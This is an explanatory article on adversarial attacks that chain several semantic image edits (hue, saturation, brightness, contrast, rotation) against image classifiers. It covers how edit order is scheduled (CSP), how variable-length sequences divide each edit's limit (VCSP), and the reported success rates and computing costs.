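# Adversarial attacks that chain several image edits, and how the length of the chain affects success and visibility

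## What it means to fool a classifier with several image edits

An image classifier is a program, today usually a neural network, that takes the pixel values of a picture and returns a label such as "ship" or "dog". An adversarial example is a picture that someone has altered so that the classifier returns a wrong label, although a person would still recognise the object. The best-known way to make one is to add faint noise to the pixels. Other attacks use ordinary photo edits, such as shifting the hue, rotating the picture slightly, or increasing the brightness or contrast a little. An attacker can also apply several of these edits in sequence, and must then choose which edits to use, in what order, how strong to make each one and how many to apply. Each additional edit gives the attacker another chance to cause a wrong label, but it may also make the tampering easier to see.

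Most direct measurements of these attacks come from papers published between 2017 and 2023. They cover the convolutional networks of those years (VGG, ResNet and their relatives) and mostly use two standard collections of labelled photographs, CIFAR-10 (ten classes, 32-by-32-pixel images) and ImageNet (1,000 classes, larger images). The figures don't describe the vision systems of 2026.

### Pixel noise, semantic edits and the attacker's access

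Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, put two conditions on an adversarial example x′ made from an image x. The classifier C must give the two images different labels, C(x) ≠ C(x′), and the two must look alike to a person. Nobody can state the second condition exactly without a formal account of human vision, so most researchers replaced it with a bound on a norm, a measure of the size of the change:

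$$\|x - x'\|_p \le \varepsilon$$

For p = ∞, the norm is the largest change to any single colour value, and for p = 2 it is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. A typical bound for CIFAR-10 with p = ∞ is 8/255, so no colour value may change by more than 8 on the usual 0–255 scale.

Two images that are close together in such a norm look alike, but images that are far apart can look alike too. For example, rotating an image by a few degrees moves almost every pixel and produces a large norm, yet a viewer may hardly notice it. A semantic edit, such as this rotation, is a change to an image that is set by one or a few parameters and meant to leave the content recognisable. An attacker who adds noise to a CIFAR-10 image picks 3,072 small numbers, one for each colour value, while an attacker who shifts the hue picks a single number and may change the whole picture a great deal.

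How the attacker finds that number depends on their access to the model. *Semantic Adversarial Attacks* (Joshi, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2019) defines the white-box setting as one in which the attacker has the model and its gradients. The attacker can then compute how a small change to the input would change the model's error. A black-box attacker can only submit images and see the outputs. Semantic edits suit both settings because they have so few parameters that even random guessing can be effective.

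### The first single-edit attacks

Hosseini and Poovendran (2018) used blind guessing in *Semantic Adversarial Examples*. They converted each image to the HSV colour space, which describes a pixel by its hue (position on the colour wheel), saturation (colourfulness) and value (brightness). They left the value unchanged because they argued that people recognise objects more by shape than by colour. They then shifted the hue of every pixel by one random amount and the saturation by another. The hue could land anywhere on the wheel. The range for saturation shifts started at zero and widened with each attempt, so that the search would find mild changes first. They allowed up to 1,000 attempts per image.

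The attack reduced the accuracy of a VGG16 network on CIFAR-10 from 93.6% to 5.7%. For more than 14% of the images, the first attempt, which changed only the hue, was enough. A network trained to withstand pixel noise did little better, dropping from 87.3% to 8.4%. Training on colour-shifted images helped much more, giving 69.1% accuracy under attack. The method has remained a reference point, and *SCOOTER* (2025), a framework for judging such images with human viewers, includes it as the first colour-based attack without a norm bound.

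Engstrom and colleagues did the same with geometric edits, trying every combination on a grid of rotations up to 30 degrees and shifts up to about 10% of the image size. A standard network's accuracy fell from 92.6% to 2.8% on CIFAR-10 and from 76.0% to 31.4% on ImageNet.

### Five edits and their limits

Later work on sequences settled on five edits. In *Towards Compositional Adversarial Robustness*, Hsiung, Tsai and colleagues (2022) gave each edit a formula and a limit, which is the range allowed for its parameter δ. Sun, Yao and colleagues (2023) used the same limits in *Multi-objective Evolutionary Search of Variable-length Composite Semantic Perturbations*. In the table, x stands for colour values on a scale from 0 to 1, x_H and x_S stand for hue and saturation, and "clip" means cutting values off at the ends of the stated range.

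| Edit | Result of the edit | δ that changes nothing | Limit on δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hue | $\mathrm{clip}_{[0,2\pi]}(x_H + \delta)$ | 0 | −π to π |
| Saturation | $\mathrm{clip}_{[0,1]}(x_S \cdot \delta)$ | 1 | 0.7 to 1.3 |
| Brightness | $\mathrm{clip}_{[0,1]}(x + \delta)$ | 0 | −0.2 to 0.2 |
| Contrast | $\mathrm{clip}_{[0,1]}(x \cdot \delta)$ | 1 | 0.7 to 1.3 |
| Rotation | turn by δ degrees about the centre | 0 | −10° to 10° |

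For the rotation, write θ for the angle and (c, c) for the centre of a square image. The pixel at (i, j) then moves to

$$i' = c + \cos\theta\,(i-c) + \sin\theta\,(j-c), \qquad j' = c - \sin\theta\,(i-c) + \cos\theta\,(j-c).$$

Under these limits, hue is almost unrestricted, because its range of −π to π spans the whole colour wheel, while saturation and contrast may change by at most 30%. Hosseini and Poovendran let hue wrap around the wheel, whereas the later formula clips it. If the later formula is taken literally, shifting a pink pixel at 5.5 radians by π would turn it red (2π) instead of green.

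Sun and colleagues also give two conflicting ranges for the contrast factor, −1 to 1 in the text and 0.7 to 1.3 in their list of limits. The second is surely the intended one, because a negative factor would turn every pixel black after clipping.

### Tuning one edit with gradients

With white-box access an attacker need not guess δ. The usual technique is projected gradient descent (PGD): repeated small steps that raise the classifier's loss, each followed by a return to the allowed range. The loss L is a number that grows as the classifier's output moves away from the correct label y. For an edit A with limit [α, β], step size η and classifier F, one step reads

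$$\delta^{t+1} = \mathrm{clip}_{[\alpha,\beta]}\Big(\delta^{t} + \eta\cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{\delta}\, L(F(A(x;\delta^{t})),\, y)\big)\Big).$$

The attacker draws a random starting value within the limit, applies the edit, computes whether a slightly larger δ would raise or lower the loss, and moves δ one step in the direction that raises it. In their tests, Hsiung and colleagues took T = 10 steps of size 2.5·(β − α)/2T, which is 2.5 degrees for rotation. If the search starts at 4 degrees and the loss keeps rising with the angle, the angle goes to 6.5, then 9, then 11.5, which is clipped to the limit of 10. The attack stops as soon as the label is wrong. Sun and colleagues allowed only one or two steps per edit.

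Gradients are less reliable for choosing image edits such as rotations and shifts than for choosing pixel noise. When Engstrom and colleagues used 200 gradient steps to choose the rotation and shift, the standard CIFAR-10 network kept 62.7% accuracy. Ten random tries lowered it to 20.1%, and searching the full grid lowered it to 2.8%. As a function of angle and shift, the loss has many low local peaks and flat stretches where a search that climbs from one starting point gets stuck.

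Restarting gradient tuning from several points makes it less likely to miss a harmful setting. Hsiung and colleagues compared grid search over all five edits with gradient tuning from five starting points, and gradient tuning did better with much less computation. Grids are unattractive for long sequences because the number of combinations grows so quickly: ten values for each of five edits make 100,000 combinations, against 5 × 10 × 5 = 250 gradient steps. When a gradient-tuned edit fails on an image, a harmful setting may still exist that the search missed, so success rates from such attacks are lower bounds on what the edit could do.

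### Robust accuracy and attack success rate

Papers report the outcome in two ways. Robust accuracy is the share of all test images that the classifier still labels correctly under attack. Attack success rate is the share of initially correct images that the attack turns into errors. Take 100 images, of which a classifier gets 90 right, and an attack that leaves 45 right. Clean accuracy is 90%, robust accuracy is 45%, and the attack success rate is 45 out of 90, or 50%. In general

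$$\text{attack success rate} \approx 1 - \frac{\text{robust accuracy}}{\text{clean accuracy}}.$$

The relation is only approximate because an edit sometimes corrects a mistake. On ImageNet, Hsiung and colleagues measured 76.1% accuracy for a standard ResNet-50 on clean images and 50.9% under the hue edit. The formula gives a success rate of 33.1%, but they report 34.3%. The difference suggests that the edit corrected the classifier's prediction for about one image in a hundred.

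Robust accuracy and attack success rate can lead to different conclusions about how well a network resists an attack. Under the same hue edit, a ResNet-50 that Hsiung and colleagues had hardened by training it on attacked images reached 51.0% robust accuracy, practically the same as the standard network. But its accuracy before the attack was only 60.0%, and the attack succeeded on 17.7% of the images it had classified correctly, about half the rate for the standard network. Robust accuracy measures how often a system is correct under attack, while the success rate isolates the damage the attack does.

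Within these limits, most single edits are weak. Against the standard ResNet-50 on ImageNet, rotation succeeded on 12.2% of images, brightness on 9.5%, contrast on 5.9% and saturation on 4.9%. On CIFAR-10, even hue succeeded on only 14.4%. Hosseini and Poovendran had fooled a different network on about 94% of the CIFAR-10 images it had classified correctly. They allowed the same range of hue but let saturation vary all the way from grey to full colour. The wider range probably accounts for much of that gap, so a success rate is hard to interpret without knowing the limits on the edits.

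### Choosing, mixing and chaining

An attacker can combine several weak edits in more than one way, and the literature does not always distinguish between these methods.

One option is to try each attack separately on an image and keep whichever works. This is an ensemble, and each resulting image contains only one kind of change. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, describe it as an adversary who picks the worst perturbation for each input from the union of several allowed sets.

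Tramèr and Boneh then define an attacker who mixes perturbations within a shared budget. For some β between 0 and 1, the first perturbation may use a fraction β of its limit and the second the remaining 1 − β. With β = 0.5, a noise bound of 8/255 and a rotation limit of 10 degrees, the attacker may add noise of at most 4/255 and rotate the image by at most 5 degrees. They proved that against a linear classifier, mixing two kinds of norm-bounded noise is no stronger than picking the better of the two. Mixing noise with rotations and shifts was strictly stronger in the simple statistical model they analysed, and they saw the same difference in neural networks trained on real images.

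Each edit in a sequence modifies the output of the previous one. In Hsiung and colleagues' version, each edit also keeps its own full limit instead of sharing one with the other edits. Since every edit has a setting that changes nothing, a sequence can reproduce any of its single edits, so a perfect search over its settings would fool the classifier at least as often as the ensemble.

Chaining two edits can lower a classifier's accuracy much more than choosing the better single edit for each image. Engstrom and colleagues tested rotations and shifts on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Rotations alone cut accuracy from 99.3% to 71.0%, and shifts alone cut it to 89.8%. An attacker who chose the better of the two for each image would have left accuracy above 61%, even if no digit had been vulnerable to both. Rotating and then shifting cut it to 26.0%.

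Written out, a sequence is a composed function:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = A_{s_n}\big(\cdots A_{s_2}(A_{s_1}(x;\,\delta_1);\,\delta_2)\cdots;\,\delta_n\big)$$

Here s₁ is the first edit, δ₁ is its parameter, and n is the sequence's length, meaning the number of edits including repetitions. The innermost edit in the formula is applied first. Sun and colleagues number hue, saturation, rotation, brightness and contrast from 0 to 4, so [0, 2, 1, 2] means hue, rotation, saturation and rotation again, a sequence of length four.

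Gradient tuning can be applied directly to a chain by tuning each edit in turn on the image that the earlier edits produced. Hsiung and colleagues also tried tuning all five parameters at once. With the edits in random order, this succeeded on 25.1% of images against a standard CIFAR-10 network, compared with 37.4% for tuning in turn. They suspect that the larger number of variables makes the optimisation harder.

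The name "composite adversarial attack" (CAA) refers to two different methods. *Composite Adversarial Attacks* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2020) introduced a method that chains whole attack algorithms, each starting from the output of the one before. Its pool of 32 operations holds 12 norm-bounded noise attacks (including PGD), 19 attacks without a norm bound, most of which are image corruptions, and one operation that leaves the image unchanged. Where a norm bound applies, a projection step between algorithms keeps the accumulated noise within it. Hsiung and colleagues later used the same name and abbreviation for their chains of semantic edits.

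Sun and colleagues avoid the confusion by calling the latter composite semantic perturbations (CSP). CSP applies each edit once and can optimise the order. Their own extension, variable-length composite semantic perturbations (VCSP), lets edits repeat within correspondingly narrower limits. "Semantic attack" is also ambiguous. Joshi and colleagues use the term for attacks in which a generative network changes attributes of a face, such as by adding eyeglasses, and not for edits like the five above.

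## Why the order of edits matters and how an attack chooses it

An attacker who chains five edits, using each once, can arrange them in 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 orders. The order matters because some edits do not commute, meaning that swapping them changes the result. Brightness and contrast are the clearest example.

### Edits that do not commute

Take a brightness shift of +0.2 and a contrast factor of 1.3, both at the top of their limits, and a pixel with the value 0.3. Brightening first gives 0.5, and multiplying by 1.3 then gives 0.65. In the opposite order the pixel goes to 0.39 and then to 0.59. For any shift b and factor c, the gap between the two results is

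$$(x+b)\,c-(x\,c+b)=b\,(c-1).$$

The pixel value x cancels, so swapping the two edits changes every pixel by the same amount, here 0.06, or about 15 on the 0–255 scale.

Swapping the two edits also changes which images the attacker can produce, and neither order is better for every image. Brightening first and then raising the contrast can turn x into 1.3x + 0.26. With contrast first, the same image would need a brightness shift of 0.26, which exceeds the limit of 0.2. The reverse happens when the contrast factor is below 1. Contrast first can then produce 0.7x + 0.2, while brightness first would need a shift of about 0.29.

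Clipping can also erase detail that later edits can't restore. Suppose two neighbouring pixels have the values 0.8 and 0.9, and the attacker uses a contrast factor of 1.3 and a darkening of 0.2. If the contrast edit comes first, the pixels would reach 1.04 and 1.17, but clipping sets both to 1. The darkening then takes both to 0.8, and the difference between them is lost. If the darkening comes first, the values fall to 0.6 and 0.7, and the contrast edit then raises them to 0.78 and 0.91, which preserves the difference.

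Without clipping, brightness and contrast would be the only pair of colour edits whose order mattered. Brightness adds the same amount to red, green and blue, and contrast multiplies all three by the same factor, so neither interferes with a change of hue or saturation. Clipping can make the order of other pairs matter too. Suppose a pale red pixel has red at 0.9 and green and blue at 0.5. If the attacker raises saturation by 30% and then brightness by 0.2, green and blue end at 0.58. In the opposite order, brightening clips red at 1, which washes the colour out a little, and green and blue end at 0.61. Rotating the picture before or after a colour edit gives nearly the same result, because colour edits treat a pixel the same way wherever it is. Resampling the rotated picture causes small differences, and if the software fills the empty corners with black, brightening after the rotation turns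 them grey.

With the settings held constant, order changes the picture only modestly. A uniform shift of 0.06 is much weaker than the full brightness edit of up to 0.2, which fooled the standard ImageNet network on fewer than one image in ten. But when an attack tunes each edit in turn, the order can also change the settings, because the attack tunes the first edit on the original picture and the last on a picture that four other edits have already changed. Brightness may settle on +0.2 if it is tuned first and on −0.2 if it is tuned last, because the direction that raises the loss can differ between the two pictures.

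Pixel noise is even more sensitive to its place in the chain. Its values are fitted to one exact image, and a later rotation or change of hue disturbs that fit. Hsiung and colleagues often add noise, bounded at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet, to their five edits and call the six-part chain the full attack. In one example, a network trained to withstand noise still recognised a warplane when the noise came before the five edits, but not when it came fourth, after hue, saturation and rotation. *CARBEN* (Hsiung, Tsai and colleagues, 2022) describes a browser demonstration in which users can drag the edits into another order and see the resulting image and the classifier's prediction.

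### How CSP searches for an order

Testing all 120 orders of the five edits on an image, with ten gradient steps per edit, would take 6,000 steps. CSP runs at most five rounds and uses the result of each to propose the next order, so tuning takes at most 250 steps. The *Supplementary Material* by Hsiung, Tsai and colleagues gives pseudocode for the procedure.

A round starts with the original image and a set order of edits, and the attack tunes the edits one at a time in that order. It stops as soon as the model mislabels the image, so the adversarial image may contain only the first one or two edits. Without early stopping, the success rate fell by about two percentage points, probably because later edits sometimes restore the correct label.

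If the image survives the whole chain, CSP revises the order. Gradients can't do this directly. An order is a discrete choice, and there is no such thing as moving rotation slightly earlier. Hsiung and colleagues get round this by replacing the order with a table of weights, the scheduling matrix Z. Each row of Z is a position in the sequence, each column is an edit, and the entry z_ij is the weight of edit j at position i. All rows and columns sum to 1. If every entry is 0 or 1, the matrix describes one definite order. With fractions it describes a blend, for instance

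$$Z=\begin{pmatrix}0.50&0.30&0.20\\0.45&0.35&0.20\\0.05&0.35&0.60\end{pmatrix}$$

for hue, saturation and rotation. This matrix leans towards hue in the first position and rotation in the last.

CSP then needs an image whose loss depends on these weights. The image from the round just finished is no use for the purpose, since each position in it holds a single edit and carries no information about the alternatives. So CSP builds a surrogate image, which applies all the edits at every position and averages the results by weight:

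$$x^{\,i}_{\text{surr}}=\sum_{j=1}^{n} z_{ij}\,A_j\big(x^{\,i-1}_{\text{surr}};\delta_j\big),\qquad x^{\,0}_{\text{surr}}=x.$$

In the earlier example, the pixel is 0.3, brightness adds 0.2 and contrast multiplies by 1.3. Suppose brightness has weight 0.7 at the first position and 0.3 at the second, while contrast has weights 0.3 and 0.7. After the first position the pixel is 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.39 = 0.467. After the second it is 0.3 × 0.667 + 0.7 × 0.607 ≈ 0.625. This lies between the results of the two real orders, 0.59 and 0.65, and it moves smoothly from one to the other as the weights change.

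The average is a reasonable approximation for colour edits, but averaging a rotated picture with an unrotated one gives a double exposure that no real order of edits would produce. The gradient from such an image can help find the best order but doesn't guarantee it.

*DAASH* (2025), a later method, keeps the blend as its output. It runs several norm-bounded noise attacks on an image, mixes their results with learned weights and feeds the mixture into another stage of the same kind. It learns the weights by rewarding both lower confidence in the true label and high structural similarity (SSIM, a standard measure of how alike two images look). The mixture stays within the norm bound because an average of perturbations that all respect the same bound respects it too. CSP's edits can't be averaged as simply, so it has to return to a definite order.

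With the surrogate in hand, CSP computes how fast the loss would rise if each weight grew, and updates the whole matrix at once:

$$Z^{t}=\mathcal{S}\Big(\exp\Big(Z^{t-1}+\frac{\partial L(F(x_{\text{surr}}),y)}{\partial Z^{t-1}}\Big)\Big).$$

𝒮 stands for Sinkhorn normalisation, which divides each row by its sum, then each column by its sum, and repeats. Because the exponential makes every entry positive, this process converges to a matrix whose rows and columns each sum to 1. Hsiung and colleagues stop after 20 iterations.

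For example, suppose there are two edits, brightness and contrast, and all four weights start at 0.5. The gradient is 0.4 for brightness in first place and for contrast in second, and zero for the other two entries. Adding the gradient to each weight and taking the exponential gives e^0.9 ≈ 2.46 for the two favoured entries and e^0.5 ≈ 1.65 for the others. After normalisation, the favoured entries are 0.60 and the others are 0.40.

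As printed, the formula retains little of the previous weights. Even if the next gradient is zero, it changes weights of 0.60 and 0.40 to 0.55 and 0.45, because it takes their exponentials and normalises again. With five edits, a mild preference from one round shrinks to about a fifth of its size in the next, so the latest gradient largely determines the order. The earlier workshop version, *Generalizing Adversarial Training to Composite Semantic Perturbations* by Tsai, Hsiung and colleagues (2021), instead multiplies each old weight by the exponential of its gradient, so a zero gradient leaves the matrix unchanged.

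Finally, CSP turns the weights back into an order, but the paper gives two rules for doing this, and they can disagree. Its formula picks the edit with the largest weight in each row. For the three-by-three matrix above, that gives hue, hue and rotation, which repeats hue and omits saturation. The text instead names the Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for matching items one to one with the largest total weight. It gives hue, saturation and rotation, with a total of 0.50 + 0.35 + 0.60 = 1.45. Since CSP applies each edit once, the Hungarian algorithm must be the intended rule. The attack then starts the next round with the new order.

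### Random against scheduled order

To test whether updating the order improves the attack, Hsiung and colleagues ran it in two modes. The scheduled mode updates the order as described, and the random mode shuffles it. The table gives the robust accuracy in per cent for some of their networks. "Noise-trained" marks networks trained to resist pixel noise that has a limit on the largest change to any pixel value.

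| Data and network | Clean accuracy | Five edits, random | Five edits, scheduled | Edits and noise, random | Edits and noise, scheduled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50, standard | 95.2 | 59.7 | 44.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50, noise-trained | 87.0 | 31.5 | 21.3 | 10.8 | 3.7 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-34, standard | 94.0 | 46.0 | 29.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-34, noise-trained | 84.9 | 16.6 | 8.1 | 5.8 | 1.5 |
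| ImageNet, ResNet-50, standard | 76.1 | 31.2 | 20.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50, noise-trained | 62.4 | 14.0 | 9.0 | 7.1 | 2.8 |

Scheduling the edits lowered accuracy unless it was already zero. Noise alone reduces the standard networks' accuracy to zero, so the order can't matter for them once the chain includes noise. For the noise-trained ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, scheduling cut the number of correctly classified images by about a third compared with applying the five edits in random order, and by about two thirds when the chain also included noise. Averaged over all the networks tested and both kinds of attack, scheduling raised the attack success rate by 9 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 7 on ImageNet.

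Hsiung and colleagues also ran the full attack on CIFAR-10 ten times from different starting points and compared the modes with paired t-tests, which measure the average difference relative to its variation between runs. They report p < 0.001 for all models, so luck in the starting points is unlikely to explain the gap on the hardened networks. Both modes left 0.0% on the standard networks, so any difference there is too small to matter. The tests do not cover ImageNet or the attack without noise, but the reported spread for the five edits on CIFAR-10 is at most half a point, while the gaps in the table are 8 to 16 points.

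Scheduling the order of edits evidently helps more when the rest of the attack is poorly tuned. In the 2021 version, Tsai and colleagues reported that the noise-trained ResNet-50 had a robust accuracy of 44.4% under random order and 25.1% under scheduled order, a gap of 19 points. The later paper used the same limits on the edits and found a gap of 10, because the attack lowered accuracy by a further 13 points under random order but only 4 under scheduled order. The versions differ in several details, including the matrix update and the treatment of hue, which wrapped round the colour wheel in 2021.

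### What scheduling costs

Sun and colleagues timed CSP on a single graphics card, with two gradient steps per edit. Attacking a VGG19 network with the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images took 51 seconds with a fixed order and 381 seconds with a scheduled one. On the other four networks they tested, the scheduled attack took 9 to 11 times as long as the fixed one. On DenseNet121, the time rose from a little over three minutes to 36 minutes.

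On 500 ImageNet images the factor was smaller, from 1.9 to 5.5, probably because of early stopping. The fixed order had already fooled most of these networks on more than 80% of the images they had classified correctly, so few images were left for the later rounds. The factor was highest for GoogleNet, which had the highest robust accuracy under the fixed order (21.6%), and lowest for MobileNetV2, whose robust accuracy was 5.5%.

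The computation required also grows with the number of edits. A longer chain needs more tuning in every round, and creating the surrogate image involves applying every edit at every position, so five edits require 25 applications and six require 36. In *CARBEN*, Hsiung and colleagues warn users that computing time rises significantly with each attack they switch on.

The extra computation is a bigger problem during training, because the defender has to attack every batch of images anew. Hsiung and colleagues trained classifiers on their own composed attacks, which they call generalized adversarial training (GAT). On eight graphics cards, a ResNet-50 took about 16 hours to train with random orders and 28 with scheduled ones, and a WideResNet-34 took 28 and 55. With scheduled orders, the ResNet-50 withstood the five edits about equally well (66.6% robust accuracy versus 66.0%), and its robust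 accuracy against the full attack rose by 3 points. For ImageNet, where training took three days on 64 cards, they used only random orders.

### How much of the gain is due to order

Besides picking an order, scheduling computes extra gradients. If it also gives the attack more rounds, the attack makes more attempts on each image, so a fair comparison has to hold the number of attempts constant.

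In the pseudocode, random mode shuffles the order after every failed round and gets the same number of rounds as scheduled mode, so the random attack succeeds if any one of up to five random orders works. The commands for reproducing the results in *Composite-Adv*, the code Hsiung, Tsai and colleagues published with the paper, also give both modes ten gradient steps per edit. If the experiments followed the pseudocode, scheduled mode had only one extra gradient computation per round, for the surrogate image, on top of about fifty for tuning. That is too little extra computation to explain a gap of ten points, so the gap would be due to the better choice of orders.

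The timings give some reason to doubt that the order of edits alone explains the scheduled attack's advantage. The pseudocode also allows several rounds for a fixed order, so scheduling should add only the time needed to compute the surrogate image. In the runs that Sun and colleagues timed, a round took ten gradient steps. Even if each of the surrogate's 25 edit applications took as long as a full gradient step, which is far too generous, a scheduled round would take 3.5 times as long as a fixed one. On CIFAR-10, they found that the scheduled attack took 7.5 to 11 times as long, so their fixed-order runs almost certainly had fewer rounds, perhaps only one. Some of the drop in VGG19's robust accuracy, from 43.3% under the fixed order to 20.6% under the scheduled one, therefore probably comes from the additional rounds. Sun and colleagues did not time the random mode, so their timings can't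 show whether it also had fewer rounds in Hsiung and colleagues' experiments.

Cleaner evidence comes from experiments without any scheduling. Hsiung and colleagues paired noise with one semantic edit at a time and ran each pair in both orders on ImageNet. The standard network failed on practically every image either way. For the noise-trained ResNet-50, the attack success rates in per cent were:

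| Edit paired with noise | Edit first, noise last | Noise first, edit last |
|---|---|---|
| Hue | 72.3 | 64.6 |
| Saturation | 52.4 | 49.1 |
| Rotation | 60.6 | 52.5 |
| Brightness | 56.5 | 50.9 |
| Contrast | 58.2 | 48.8 |

Both columns use the same two components with the same limits, so the differences of 3 to 9 points are due to order. Noise worked better last in all five pairs, which would be expected if later edits spoil its fit to the picture. For the same network, scheduling the full attack raised the success rate from 88.7% to 95.5%. This gain of about 7 points is within the range produced by swapping the two components, so a better position for the noise could explain it even if extra attempts had no effect.

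No such test exists for two semantic edits, and the evidence is thinner for chains without noise. Sun and colleagues compared two orders of the same five edits against a hardened ImageNet network. Robust accuracy was 50.8% with the order rotation, hue, saturation, brightness, contrast, and 46.5% with the order brightness, contrast, rotation, hue, saturation. On a test set of 500 images, the difference is about 20 pictures. Brightness precedes contrast in both orders, so the arithmetic behind the 0.65 and 0.59 pixel doesn't explain the difference. It must come from clipping, from resampling and corners, or from tuning the edits in a different order, though chance in the random starting values may add to it. Tuning is the most likely cause, since order has only small direct effects on the picture.

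In another ablation, on the standard CIFAR-10 ResNet-50, scheduling raised the attack success rate by 16 percentage points when Hsiung and colleagues tuned the edits in turn, but by only 6 when they tuned all the parameters together. This fits the idea that order matters largely because it determines what each edit is tuned against. But the pattern did not hold for a noise-trained WideResNet-34, where the gain was about 10 points with either kind of tuning. Joint tuning is also the weaker attack, which makes the two kinds of tuning harder to compare.

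Hsiung and colleagues head a further ablation with the claim that order scheduling and gradient tuning are essential, but they replaced both at once, so the ablation can't separate their effects. They trained networks on images with random edits in random orders, then tested them against attacks. The best of these networks kept 47.5% accuracy under the scheduled five-edit attack, against 67.8% for a GAT network of the same design. The GAT network was also trained with random orders, so its advantage can't come from scheduling. The gradient tuning of the edits during training is the more plausible source.

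## Repeating edits while keeping the total change within a limit

VCSP, the variable-length model of Sun and colleagues, lets an attacker use the same edit more than once, for example by rotating the picture twice with another edit in between. If each rotation could use the full limit of 10 degrees, the two could turn the picture by 20 degrees, and a higher success rate might only reflect the bigger change. VCSP therefore divides the limit on an edit among its uses, so each of the two rotations can be at most 5 degrees.

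### The variable-length model

Write m for the number of different edits available, n for the length of the sequence and s₁, …, sₙ for the edits in it. With the edits numbered from 0, the problem that Sun and colleagues pose is

$$\min_{s}\;\big(\text{robust accuracy}(s),\; L_2(s)\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad s_i\in\{0,\dots,m-1\},\quad m\le n\le n_{\max}.$$

L₂(s) is the average distance between the attacked pictures and the originals, measured in the p = 2 norm. An attacker wants both quantities to be small, but a sequence that lowers one may raise the other, so the search has to balance them.

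In their main experiments, Sun and colleagues used all five edits and set the maximum length at eight, so each sequence had five to eight edits. They also defined smaller collections of three edits (hue, saturation and rotation) and four edits (those three plus brightness), with minimum lengths of three and four.

These conditions allow a sequence to omit some edits. Five rotations of up to 2 degrees each would be valid, and so would any of the 120 orders available to CSP. With the same tuning, the best VCSP sequence must therefore do at least as well as the best fixed CSP order, if the search finds it.

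The limit on an edit depends on how often that edit occurs in the whole sequence. If a sequence has two rotations, each is limited to 5 degrees, and adding a third lowers the limit on each to 3.3 degrees. Repeating an edit to lengthen a sequence therefore means weakening the earlier uses of that edit.

### Dividing the limit among repeated edits

When an edit adds an amount, dividing its limit by the number of uses keeps the total within the original range. If the limit is −a to a and the edit occurs r times, each use is limited to −a/r to a/r. Sun and colleagues give divided limits of −5 to 5 degrees for each of two rotations and −π/2 to π/2 for each of two hue shifts.

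The paper gives no rule for saturation and contrast, whose factors multiply instead of adding, and it links to no code that would settle the question. For two edits, one option is to halve each limit's distance from 1, the factor that changes nothing, so that the range 0.7 to 1.3 becomes 0.85 to 1.15. Two factors of 1.15 then multiply to 1.3225, slightly above the original limit of 1.3, while two factors of 0.85 multiply to 0.7225 and so can't reach the lower limit of 0.7.

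Taking roots gives the exact division. For an edit with limit α to β that occurs r times, each factor should lie between

$$\alpha^{1/r}\quad\text{and}\quad\beta^{1/r},$$

because r such factors then multiply to something between α and β. For two uses the range is about 0.837 to 1.140. The table compares the options for an edit that occurs twice.

| Edit | Limit for one use | Limit for each of two uses | Combined range |
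|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation | −10° to 10° | −5° to 5° | −10° to 10° |
| Hue | −π to π | −π/2 to π/2 | −π to π |
| Brightness | −0.2 to 0.2 | −0.1 to 0.1 | −0.2 to 0.2 |
| Saturation or contrast, halving the distance from 1 | 0.7 to 1.3 | 0.85 to 1.15 | 0.7225 to 1.3225 |
| Saturation or contrast, taking square roots | 0.7 to 1.3 | 0.837 to 1.140 | 0.7 to 1.3 |

The excess from halving the distance is small. With contrast, the excess changes a pixel by at most about 4 on the 0–255 scale. More repetitions increase it only slightly, since the combined factor stays below e^0.3 ≈ 1.35 however often the edit occurs. Halving the end points works for rotation but would be a serious mistake here, because the resulting range of 0.35 to 0.65 leaves out 1, so every saturation edit would drain colour from the picture.

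The choice affects the published results. Sun and colleagues report three different sequences of seven or eight edits that their searches selected. All three apply saturation twice, and none repeats contrast or hue.

### Clipping and edits in between

The combined ranges in the table assume that repeated edits add up or multiply, which can fail when pixel values are clipped. Suppose an attacker brightens a picture by 0.1 and later darkens it by 0.1. A pixel at 0.5 goes to 0.6 and back to 0.5. A pixel at 0.95 would go to 1.05, but clipping sets it to 1, and darkening then lowers it to 0.9. The two parameters sum to zero, yet every pixel that started above 0.9 ends at 0.9, so any detail among those pixels is lost.

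A single brightness edit can't have this effect, because it shifts all unclipped pixels by the same amount. Each pixel still changes by at most 0.2, because each edit moves it by at most 0.1 and clipping can only reduce that. So dividing the limit among the edits still caps the total change, but it no longer ensures that one edit within the original limit could have produced the same picture.

Saturation behaves the same way. Multiplying a saturation of 0.95 by 1.15 and then by 1/1.15 should restore it, but clipping at 1 after the first step leaves it at 0.87. Hue has this problem only if the software clips it, as the published formula does, because opposite shifts cancel when hue wraps round the colour wheel.

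Another edit between the two uses also changes the total. The sequence that the search selected for ImageNet begins with brightness and contrast and applies brightness again later. Ignoring the other edits, two brightness shifts b₁ and b₂ around a contrast factor c turn a pixel x into

$$c\,(x+b_1)+b_2 = c\,x+c\,b_1+b_2.$$

With c = 1.3 and both shifts at 0.1, the result is 1.3x + 0.23. A single brightness edit of 0.2 would give 1.3x + 0.26 before the contrast edit and 1.3x + 0.20 after it. The divided edit always falls between these two, so it stays within what CSP could do by choosing the order. Splitting an edit can therefore limit the changes available to the attacker, because the divided edit can't reproduce the stronger of the two orders.

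Rotation comes closest to the ideal case because two rotations about the same centre equal one rotation by the sum of the angles, and colour edits in between make almost no difference. Opposite rotations cancel exactly in angle, but they don't fully restore the image. Turning a square picture by 5 degrees pushes about 4% of its area out of the frame, and turning it back does not recover those corners. If the software fills empty areas with black, about 41 of the 1,024 pixels in a CIFAR-10 image end up black, although the net rotation is zero.

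### Re-projection, the alternative for pixel noise

Mao and colleagues also had to limit accumulating changes when they chained noise attacks, but each attack in their chain can have its own full bound instead of a share of the limit. Between attacks, a re-projection step compares the current image with the original. If the total change exceeds a global bound, the step clips or rescales the change to fit.

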